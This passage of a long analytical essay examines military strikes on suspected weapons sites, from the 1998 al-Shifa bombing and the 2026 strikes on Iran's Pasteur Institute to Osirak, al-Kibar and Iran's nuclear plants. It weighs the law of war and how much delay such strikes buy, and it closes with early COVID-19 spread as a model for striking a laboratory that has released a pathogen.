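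People who knew the plant also disputed the American description of it. The German ambassador, Werner Daum, told his ministry on the day of the bombing that nobody could call it a chemical weapons factory, since it mainly made antibiotics, malaria drugs and other medicines. Thomas Carnaffin, a British engineer who was technical manager during its construction, said it was neither secret nor heavily guarded, although American officials had described a heavily guarded site with no sign of ordinary business. Barletta found no evidence that the plant had ever been involved in making chemical weapons. Officials in Washington later conceded that they had no proof that it had made or stored nerve gas or had a link to bin Laden.

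### The officials' defence

Clinton's senior officials never withdrew the accusation. William Cohen, the former secretary of defence, told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that intelligence chiefs, describing their confidence in the target, had said "it never gets better than this". He cited links between the organisation that built the plant and both bin Laden and Iraq's chemical weapons programme, unusual security during construction, the physical evidence and reports from human sources. Al Gore, Berger, Tenet and the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke also stood by the decision.

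Some evidence supports their case. A State Department official said that one of bin Laden's money managers had claimed that bin Laden invested in the plant. The plant's general manager had lived in a house where bin Laden once lived. In April 2000 the National Security Council staff reviewed the intelligence and concluded, in a memo co-signed by McCarthy, that the CIA's assessment was valid. Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaeda defector, testified in 2001 that members of the network had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum in about 1993 or 1994, though al-Shifa did not open until 1997.

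This may explain why reasonable people believed the accusation, but it does not show that the plant made nerve agent. The officials also had a comparatively easy case to judge, because EMPTA has few known uses and its presence was therefore stronger evidence of weapons work than dual-use biological equipment would have been.

### One recorded death and an uncounted number of others

The recorded casualties of the missile strike were one employee killed and ten or eleven other people wounded. Any larger figure is an estimate of people who died later because medicines or relief did not reach them.

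Al-Shifa was one of Sudan's main sources of drugs for malaria and livestock. *The Guardian* reported a month after the strike that the factory had supplied half the country's medicines and that Sudan had no chloroquine, then the standard treatment for malaria. The British government refused requests to send emergency supplies. Human Rights Watch reported that the strike also led American relief workers to leave Sudan for fear of reprisals, which postponed many projects, including one in the south where more than fifty people were dying every day.

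Daum wrote in 2001 that "several tens of thousands" of deaths seemed a reasonable guess. He conceded that the number was hard to assess, and he had no data to support it, such as a count of deaths or a comparison of mortality before and after the strike. When the linguist Noam Chomsky attributed a similar figure partly to Human Rights Watch in a 2002 interview, the organisation replied that it had done no research on civilian deaths from the attack. Some people very probably died for lack of medicine, but a sound estimate would need to establish how many patients went untreated and how quickly Sudan replaced the drugs with imports.

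### The Pasteur Institute of Iran

The Pasteur Institute of Iran, in central Tehran, handles dangerous microbes because its job is to identify them. The Pasteur Institute in Paris helped found it in 1920, and it has been independent since 1946. In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, explosions wrecked part of it.

Reports differ about when the Pasteur Institute was hit. Al-Monitor published *Iran says strikes hit historic Pasteur Institute in Tehran* (2026) on 2 April, the day an Iranian spokesman released photographs of the ruins, and many readers assumed that the attack had just happened. *The Destruction of Iran's Pasteur Institute During the War* (Mousavi, 2026), an article for the exile broadcaster Radio Zamaneh, reports that a journalist from the Iranian newspaper *Shargh* visited the site and established that missiles had hit it on 28 February, 6 March and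 23 March. The institute's own account, *Extensive Damage and Reconstruction Challenges at the Pasteur Institute of Iran* (Bahrami, 2026), also counts three raids, the last on 23 March. That account appeared on 31 March, two days before the photographs, so the damage they show cannot date from 2 April.

According to Bahrami, the raids destroyed or severely damaged about 1,600 square metres of buildings, and another 20,000 or so need repair. NDTV (2026) reported that explosions wrecked 23,000 square metres of laboratories, but that figure is the area of the whole site. The lost units include the malaria department, the cell bank, clinical research and biotechnology. The raids also destroyed biological samples, and the institute expects to have to replace its stocks of bacteria and viruses.

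*As attacks escalate, Iran's universities become targets* (Stone 2026, *Science*) also lists among the facilities hit national reference laboratories, a virology laboratory, a vaccination unit and two centres that worked with the World Health Organization (WHO) on rabies and on diseases carried by insects and ticks. No staff were hurt, because the missiles came outside working hours.

### What Iran lost in disease surveillance

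A reference laboratory confirms diagnoses that local hospitals cannot make and identifies the strain, so health officials can tell when scattered cases belong to one outbreak. On 2 April the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the institute "was rendered unable to continue delivering health services", in a statement reproduced by NDTV.

Mahmoud Reza Pourkarim and four colleagues, including the Belgian virologist Marc Van Ranst, gave more detail in *The Lancet* on 16 May. According to extracts in Tehran Times' *Scholars urge ‘full restoration’ of Pasteur Institute of Iran* (2026), they wrote that the laboratories for genomic surveillance, rabies, HIV, viral hepatitis and insect- and tick-borne diseases "were completely lost". Genomic surveillance tracks how microbes spread and change by reading their genes. They warned that regional outbreaks may now go without a timely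 response. The Pasteur Network (2026), an alliance of 32 institutes that includes the one in Tehran, also warned that such damage can weaken the detection of outbreaks beyond a country's borders.

The institute's statements are less bleak. Bahrami wrote that its reference laboratories were still operating, and Mousavi reports that the institute moved some equipment and diagnostic work to branches in Tajrish, Amol and Karaj. Production of vaccines against hepatitis B, tuberculosis and other diseases escaped serious harm. The accounts are compatible if the central site stopped working and the branches took over some of its functions. However, an institute hoping for money to rebuild has reason to stress both its losses and its resilience.

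This is a perverse result for anyone who fears an engineered pathogen. If a new outbreak in Iran now grows ten times larger before doctors recognise it, they lose 3.3 doubling times of warning.

### Did anything escape?

There are no known reports of a release. The institute's director, epidemiologist Ehsan Mostafavi, told Stone that no pathogens appeared to have escaped and that monitoring after the strikes had found no biological hazard. Mousavi reports that when warnings spread about contaminated dust, the institute and the health ministry said staff had moved sensitive materials to safe places before the attacks. They added that the heat of the explosions could have killed any microbes left behind.

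These assurances come from the institute and its government, which had an interest in calming the neighbourhood, and no independent team has published a check. They are still plausible, because the staff had more than three weeks between the first and last raids to move anything left on the site. Several of the pathogens mentioned in the reports, such as rabies virus and malaria parasites, also do not spread readily from person to person, so an escape might have infected a few people without starting an epidemic. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if missiles hit a laboratory that had no warning and held a contagious engineered virus.

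### Why the missiles hit it

Neither the United States nor Israel has publicly accused the institute of making weapons. Mousavi wrote in June that neither government had named it or confirmed hitting it, though both had spoken in general terms of striking "dual-use research centers" in Tehran. However, Haber.ba's *Stravične slike iz Teherana* (2026), a Bosnian report that took the remark from another outlet, says an Israeli army spokesman told Sky News that the target was a military headquarters the regime had deliberately built near the institute. The spokesman also said that Israel does not target research or medical institutions.

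The physical evidence is mixed on whether the institute was attacked directly. In its first statement, which the Iranian news agency ILNA (2026) published in the week of the last raid, the institute blamed the damage on blast waves and shrapnel, which fits a strike on a nearby target. Officers at the site told the *Shargh* reporter that nobody had attacked the institute directly, but health ministry officials say it was attacked directly. The institute stands among government buildings that the attackers bombed repeatedly, so a near miss or a misjudged blast is the more likely explanation.

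Rumours that the institute worked on chemical and biological weapons circulated anyway. The laboratories listed in the ILNA report show how such rumours can take hold. They cover plague, tularaemia, anthrax, botulism and viral haemorrhagic fevers, much the same diseases that weapons programmes have studied. Any country that wants to recognise these diseases needs such laboratories, but a country that wanted to hide a weapons programme would need them too.

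### A drug factory bombed over fentanyl

The closest parallel to al-Shifa in the 2026 war is Israel's bombing on 31 March of Tofigh Daru, a Tehran company that makes cancer drugs and anaesthetics. Israel said the company had supplied fentanyl, a powerful opioid, to SPND, an Iranian military research organisation, for work on chemical weapons, according to Business Standard's *Israel strikes Iran factory, says it supplied fentanyl for chemical weapons* (2026). Iran said the company made only hospital drugs. Farhadi (2026) notes in *Bombing of Iran's medical infrastructure endangers patients* that nobody could independently verify either account.

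Both accounts could be true, since hospitals use fentanyl for severe pain and Russian forces probably used a fentanyl derivative to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre in 2002. *Israeli Strikes Target Iran’s Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours further strikes, argues that such sites are legitimate targets because Iran deliberately mixes military and civilian work. It also places Tofigh Daru "at the Pasteur Institute", but the WHO and news reports treat them as two separate sites that missiles hit on different dates.

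Even if Israel's accusation is correct, the strike probably did more harm to patients than to any weapons programme. A weapons laboratory needs modest amounts of a drug and can buy them elsewhere. FDD itself says that an Iranian military university bought another sedative from Chinese exporters in 2014, and it urges the US and Israel to watch foreign supply chains. Hospitals need large, regular deliveries. Iran's deputy health minister said the missiles had completely destroyed the production lines. Hassan Nayeb-Hashem, an exiled Iranian doctor, told Farhadi that the company had made 50 essential drug ingredients and that Iran would find them extremely hard to import during the war.

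### What the law of war protects

The Geneva Conventions protect hospitals, and Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends that protection to other medical units, including "preventive medicine centres and institutes". The Pasteur Institute's normal work fits that description. A medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian role, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the other side ignores it.

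A drug factory has the weaker protection of an ordinary civilian object. Under Article 52 of the protocol, an attacker may strike it only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilian purposes, the attacker must presume it is civilian. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to call off an attack that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. This last rule also applies to Israel's explanation for the damage to the Pasteur Institute. The headquarters next door may be a lawful target, but an attacker must still avoid excessive harm to the civilians and civilian buildings around it.

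The United States and Iran have signed the protocol but not ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Many of its rules bind them anyway as customary law, though they dispute some details. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual rejected the presumption of civilian status until a 2023 revision.

Lawyers disagree less about these rules than about the evidence needed to satisfy them. Janina Dill, an Oxford scholar, says in the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *Universities in Iran targeted as conflict escalates raising legal concerns* that attacks raise acute legal concerns when it is uncertain whether a site is a military target. Times Higher Education's *Universities are not military targets* goes further, arguing that dual-use potential is never enough to justify an attack and that a claim that a civilian site is cover for military work needs specific evidence that outsiders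 can check. Governments will seldom meet that standard, because publishing the evidence can expose their sources. But the secret evidence against al-Shifa turned out to be weak, and keeping it secret delayed that discovery.

The protocol gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, because an attack on them could release dangerous forces. It does not give this protection to laboratories that hold pathogens, including engineered ones. For these laboratories, the danger of a release is just one of the harms that the attacker must weigh against the expected advantage.

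### Accusations as grounds for force

A site's protection depends on how it is used, so a government that wants to attack it, or to justify having attacked it, has a reason to allege a hidden use. Russia's claims about Ukrainian laboratories are a well-known recent example.

Ukraine's public health laboratories, like those of most countries, keep samples of dangerous microbes to diagnose disease. The United States had paid to improve many of these laboratories under a programme that grew out of the effort to secure Soviet weapons. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. On 6 March its defence ministry alleged that Ukraine had hurriedly destroyed plague, anthrax and other pathogens to hide a Pentagon-funded military programme. Ten days later President Vladimir Putin cited the alleged programme in defending the invasion.

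The WHO told Reuters that month that it had strongly recommended that Ukraine destroy high-threat pathogens to prevent "any potential spills", but did not say when it had given the advice. The advice was sensible, since shelling or a power cut could breach a laboratory's containment, and the Tehran institute says it took a similar precaution by moving its materials. Yet an accuser can present the destruction of pathogens as the destruction of evidence. Leaving the samples in place would have been dangerous, and Russia could still have cited them as proof of the programme.

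The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 11 March 2022 that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia then used the Biological Weapons Convention's procedures to call a consultative meeting of the treaty's members, which did not settle the matter, and to ask the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November 2022 only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation came after the invasion and so cannot have caused it, but it gave Russia a defence that no outside body could refute to everyone's satisfaction, because the convention has no inspectors.

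In November 2026 Israel made an accusation of this type, telling the United States and Gulf governments that Iran was considering using chemical weapons, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel said to tell skeptical US, Gulf countries that Iran may use*, which cites *The New York Times*. Some American officials reportedly suspected that Israel was trying to draw President Donald Trump back into full-scale combat. Gulf governments found the briefings "unserious" because they offered assessments instead of evidence, though other officials took the warning seriously. On 4 November, Yehoshua's (2026) *Iran has no chemical capability threatening Israel, defense official says* reported a defence official's view that contradicted the warning.

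Israeli media then linked the alleged weapons to Iran's pharmaceutical industry. On 25 November the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that Israel was "putting Iranian patients in the crosshairs", according to *Iran’s Araghchi Slams Israel Over Chemical Weapons Claims* (DeCamp, 2026), on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. His denial proves nothing, since Iran would deny the charge whether or not it were true. International inspectors could test the charge, as UN inspectors eventually did at Al Hakam, if Iran let them into the factories and Israel told them which ones to visit.

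## Bombed nuclear sites from Osirak to Iran: how much delay strikes buy

Iran has kept international inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, so nobody outside the country can measure what the bombing achieved. People arguing for or against strikes on laboratories and data centres often cite strikes on nuclear sites, because no other kind of target has such a long record. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Until 2025, the two clearest preventive strikes were Israel's, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

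A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Reactors produce plutonium as they burn uranium fuel. Enrichment plants, which usually use centrifuges, raise the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Both kinds of plant can serve civilian or military purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, inspects them to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

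### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different model that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France refused and supplied a type that made much less plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the deal the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

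Israel spent about seven years trying to stop the project by other means. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) lists many appeals to France, Italy, West Germany and the United States, along with press campaigns and sabotage that many people attributed to Israel. Saboteurs blew up the reactor cores in a French factory in 1979, and an Egyptian engineer working for Iraq was murdered in a Paris hotel in 1980. Iranian aircraft bombed the site that September but did little damage.

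Israel's air force began planning a raid in 1977, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin's cabinet approved one in principle in October 1980. The pilots practised for more than nine months. On 7 June 1981 eight aircraft flew for an hour and a half and destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor had still not started up more than five years after the French sale. The Israeli government said it had to attack before it did, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Ford thinks domestic politics had more to do with the timing. Begin had been trailing in the polls and won the election three weeks after the raid.

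On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, recognised Iraq's right to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The resolution imposed no sanctions, which Ford credits to American pressure. Israel's defenders pointed out that Iraq had never signed an armistice with Israel, and claimed anticipatory self-defence. The second claim is hard to square with the Caroline test, which requires that there be no time to deliberate, since Israel had deliberated for four years.

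### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the Osirak raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Ford estimates a delay of at least five to ten years. Their argument seems simple, since Iraq had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991.

Reiter disputes this, arguing first that the reactor could have made little plutonium. The table lists the estimates he collects. The last column divides 5 kg, the amount of plutonium in a sophisticated bomb, by each estimate to give the time needed to make enough for one bomb. Iraq may not have been able to design such a bomb, so the real times would probably have been longer.

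| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

These figures assume that nobody intervened. French technicians worked at the reactor every day and IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to divert enough plutonium for one bomb. The reactor would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel.

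Critics of this argument note that inspectors came every two weeks at most, and that Iraq kept them out for a few months in 1980 after the Iranian raid. Reiter answers that French technicians stayed on site during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. That is a good answer for the early 1980s, but Iraq had promised the technicians access only until 1989.

Reiter also argues that the raid made Saddam want a bomb more. Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a secret programme. Over the following years it grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and its budget from $400 million to $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the secret work went on elsewhere. Having lost its reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. By August 1990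 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

The raid's defenders take the same switch as proof that the raid worked. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence Reiter considers the best, argues that the raid forced Iraq into enrichment, which proved too difficult for it. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that each side was partly right, because the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before but also pushed Iraq towards a harder and slower route to a bomb. She described the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in an essay by Jeffrey Fields on Iranians.global). A decade after the raid, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons.

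Some of the evidence conflicts. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, which suggests that some kind of programme existed before the raid. His source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and inspectors accused of exaggeration. Other accounts come from scientists who had their own reasons to blame Israel for what they later built. But The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that the State Department's intelligence branch also thought at the time that the raid might have done more harm than good, and predicted that Iraq would evade inspectors for years.

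How much credit Israel's raid deserves depends on what would have happened without it. If Iraq would eventually have expelled the French and run the reactor for weapons, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years. If inspections would have prevented that, the raid destroyed a monitored plant and prompted a much larger secret programme. The second case seems more likely, at least until the late 1980s. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 does not settle the question, because its engineers had not yet solved the problems of designing a weapon, whichever fuel they used. The war and inspections that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait ended the programme.

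### Syria's reactor

Israel's second raid went better. In September 2007 its aircraft wrecked a reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. North Korea was helping to build the reactor, which had not yet started up. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected that attacking a sovereign country without warning or justification would create "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned Israel, however, and Fuhrmann notes that some observers inferred that they secretly approved. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the ruins, but IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium there the following year.

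Syria is not known to have tried again. Unlike Iraq, it depended on a foreign builder and had few specialists of its own, so it lost most of its capability when the building was destroyed. Within four years of the strike, it was also in a civil war.

### What the statistics add

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which they judged that a state had attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

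The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate this large relative to its standard error would rarely arise by chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 when they reran the calculation with the original data and code. This rules out an arithmetic error, but it does not test whether other reasonable models would give similar results.

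In an earlier version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) also concluded that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. But such fear seems to have mattered in some cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation. Because the data include abandoned plans as well as actual raids, they show more clearly why states consider attacks than why they decide against them.

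*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines how much attacks delay nuclear programmes, covering 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because pilots missed or planners did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to building a bomb, when international law gives a state the weakest grounds for using force.

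Sixteen cases is a small sample, and only a handful took place outside a war. Nobody can observe how fast a bombed programme would otherwise have moved, so each estimate of delay depends on a judgement like the one about Osirak. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the record probably makes strikes look more effective than they would be against the targets that governments left alone. Kreps and Fuhrmann thought Iran lacked many of the conditions that had helped earlier attackers.

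### Iran after June 2025

Iran had spread its nuclear work over several sites, and its enrichment plant at Fordow was deep inside a mountain. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the bombing continued until 24 June. The United States joined on 22 June, hitting Fordow, the main enrichment complex at Natanz and the nuclear centre at Isfahan.

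American and international officials soon gave very different accounts of the damage:

| Source, June and July 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| President Donald Trump | Programme "obliterated" |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked preliminary assessment | Delay of a few months |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | Several key sites destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
| IAEA director general Rafael Grossi | Some enrichment possible again within months |
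| Pentagon spokesman | Delay of one to two years, probably closer to two |

Some of these estimates are for different tasks. Rebuilding everything Iran lost would take years, but setting up a small enrichment line in a new place might take months if Iran still had centrifuges, trained people and partly enriched uranium.

Before the attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons use. Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). By that measure, an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the stock would leave enough for one bomb. Trump has repeatedly claimed that the bombing destroyed the uranium, but the IAEA has not been able to check. In June 2026 Grossi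 described a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the attacks.

Iran may also have a plant that no inspector has ever seen. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats suspect that it is in tunnels under Isfahan that the attackers targeted (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Satellites have photographed vehicles moving near the tunnels, but the pictures cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

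Even the governments that carried out the June 2025 strikes did not consider the matter settled. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and Trump said the purpose was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated across the region, including against data centres in the Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but in November the war had not formally ended.

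Accounts differ on what the second war did to the nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that attackers hit some of them again. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on them since 2025. Both can be right if the later strikes did little damage.

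### What inspectors know now

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Since February 2026 they have worked only at the undamaged Bushehr power station. In a report dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. The whereabouts of the near-weapons-grade stock and another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are unknown, The Business Times reports. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has or whether enrichment has stopped, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026).

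None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, except the one at Isfahan, which has not been located. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That counts in favour of the strikes, but less than it seems, because after 1981 Iraq also left its ruined reactor alone and built elsewhere.

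Iran now treats inspections as part of the conflict. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested they probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran also points out that military attacks have twice followed IAEA findings. Russia and China support its position that full inspections must wait until the attacks and threats end, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's position stonewalling, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. The United States now offers a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work.

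### The attack on China that Washington dropped

In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy and his advisers discussed preventive bombing of China's nuclear sites, and American officials talked to Taiwan about joint action, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. One senior official, William Foster, raised the idea of an "accidental drop". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) remarks that it is hard to see how anyone could have staged such an accident so deep inside China. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about helping, but Khrushchev was not interested.

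A State Department study did much to end the idea of attacking China's nuclear programme. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that the study predicted a Chinese bomb would change little, because American nuclear forces would remain far stronger and China would go on causing much the same trouble in Asia. China's main military reason for wanting the bomb was to deter attacks on its own territory. In terms of the commitment problem, the coming shift in power was too small to justify a war. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

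The test also exposed gaps in American intelligence. Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the fallout showed that it used enriched uranium. An attack on the suspected plutonium reactor alone would have missed the plant that supplied the bomb's uranium.

The study's forecast has held up well, since China has never used a nuclear weapon and the United States learned to live with its arsenal. But the forecast relied on deterrence, which can work on a government that controls its weapons and wants to survive. Deterrence cannot stop a virus that has escaped from a laboratory, so the argument for sparing China's reactors would not apply to a laboratory that was about to lose control of a dangerous virus.

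### What a strike leaves behind

Bombs can destroy a reactor or a centrifuge hall, but not what the engineers know. After the 1991 war Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge project, buried its plans and some sample parts in his garden. Neither air raids nor inspectors found them before he handed them to the Americans in 2003. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists, but Iran had trained thousands of people over several decades.

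The strongest general argument against strikes is that they drive programmes into hiding. Iraq after 1981 is the main example, and Reiter adds that Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants. Ford expects the lesson to spread, so that each new strike buys less time than the last. The policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, also warns that attacks can give the attacker a false sense of security. But Syria does not seem to have started a hidden programme after 2007, and Iran had put Fordow inside a mountain long before anyone bombed it, which suggests that a government may hide its work simply because it expects an attack.

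### Why nuclear fuel is a comparatively easy target

Nuclear fuel accumulates slowly. Suppose that a plant took T years to build up a stock at a steady rate, that a strike wrecks the plant and leaves a fraction r of the stock, and that rebuilding takes B years. The programme then needs

B + (1 − r)T

years to get back to where it was. If the stock took five years to make, as the CIA's figure for Osirak implies for one bomb, and the strike destroys nine-tenths of it, then with three years of rebuilding the delay is 7.5 years. For a threat that doubles every day, a strike that leaves the same tenth behind buys about 3.3 days. Enrichment can speed up as a country adds centrifuges, but somebody has to make and install each one.

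Nuclear work is also easier to detect than biological or software work. Reactors are large and give off heat, their fuel often comes from abroad, and traces of uranium can survive bulldozing, as they did in Syria. Enrichment plants are easier to hide, as the missing one at Isfahan shows, but they need uranium and specialised machinery that suppliers or inspectors can trace. A biological weapons plant can use ordinary fermenters and restart from a single vial. Software needs no material that inspectors could measure, and anyone with access can copy it in minutes.

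Israel could spend seven years on diplomacy and sabotage before it bombed Osirak because Iraq needed that long to get a reactor built.

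## An engineered pathogen that spreads from a laboratory

An outbreak can cross a country in two months, far less time than Iraq's reactor took to build. No government is known to have bombed a laboratory to stop a contagious engineered pathogen, so any judgement about whether such a strike could work has to rest on past outbreaks, models and strikes against other kinds of site.

A government could strike the laboratory before or after the pathogen is released. Before release, bombs might destroy the pathogen, but only if the government knew it was there. Outsiders may struggle to detect it because the work needs little space, the equipment is dual-use, and scientists developing a vaccine may handle the same microbes as people who mean harm. After release, doctors may realise that something is wrong, but a strike would not stop infected people who have already left the laboratory from spreading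 the pathogen.

### How long COVID-19 spread before anyone noticed

The best measurements of the second problem come from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether it reached people from an animal or a laboratory, but its early growth is informative either way.

The main estimate in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) dates the first infection to 4 November 2019. The team compared 583 virus genomes sampled in China up to April 2020. Because viruses collect mutations at a fairly steady rate, the comparison gave a rough date for the genomes' latest common ancestor, about 9 December 2019. The first infection came earlier, because some early chains of infection died out and left no genomes. To estimate how much earlier, the team simulated epidemics and kept the results that fitted the first reported cases.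 The 4 November date relies on newspaper reports of a case on 17 November. If those reports are wrong, the estimate moves to about 17 November.

The median estimate is that four people had caught the virus by 17 November and nine by 1 December. Doctors described the first cluster of cases in late December, and the first genome dates from 24 December, 50 days after the estimated first infection. About 1,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by the start of 2020. In the simulations, hospital admissions do not rise until mid to late December, so even an alert hospital would have had little to notice in November.

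In the simulations, infections doubled every 4.1 days. Working backwards at that rate from 1,000 infections at New Year gives about 260 on the day of the first genome. Working forwards gives about 41,000 by 23 January, when the authorities sealed off Wuhan, if nothing had slowed the spread. This calculation fails for the first few weeks. Starting from one infection on 4 November, it gives about 18,000 by New Year instead of 1,000, because it doesn't account for how often early chains of infection stall by chance.

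Suppose a laboratory had released a virus that spread at this pace, and a foreign air force had destroyed the building on the day of the first genome. About 260 people in the city would already have been carrying the virus. Even if nine-tenths of them had somehow been inside the building, the outbreak would have returned to its previous size in about two weeks.

Officials also needed time after the discovery. They first publicly declared that the virus spread between people 27 days after the first genome, long enough for the outbreak to grow almost a hundredfold. According to *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, 3,072 people with confirmed infections had fallen ill between 10 December and 19 January, the day before the declaration.

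A finding by Pekar and colleagues also weakens the case for a strike. About 70 per cent of their simulated outbreaks died out unaided, half of them by the eighth day, and none of those that died out infected more than 44 people. When they halved the number of contacts to imitate a rural community, 94.5 per cent died out. A government that bombed a laboratory on news of a single infection with a virus like the one simulated would therefore usually be trying to stop an outbreak that would soon have ended anyway. A more contagious virus would take hold more often. When the team raised the transmission rate, only 54 per cent of outbreaks died out.

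### The 2005 models of stopping a pandemic at its source

In 2005, when bird flu was killing people in South-East Asia who had caught it from poultry, two teams used computer simulations to test whether health officials could stop an outbreak of a human form at its source. Both teams simulated giving antiviral drugs as a precaution to healthy people near a patient and keeping people apart in various ways, but neither considered military force.

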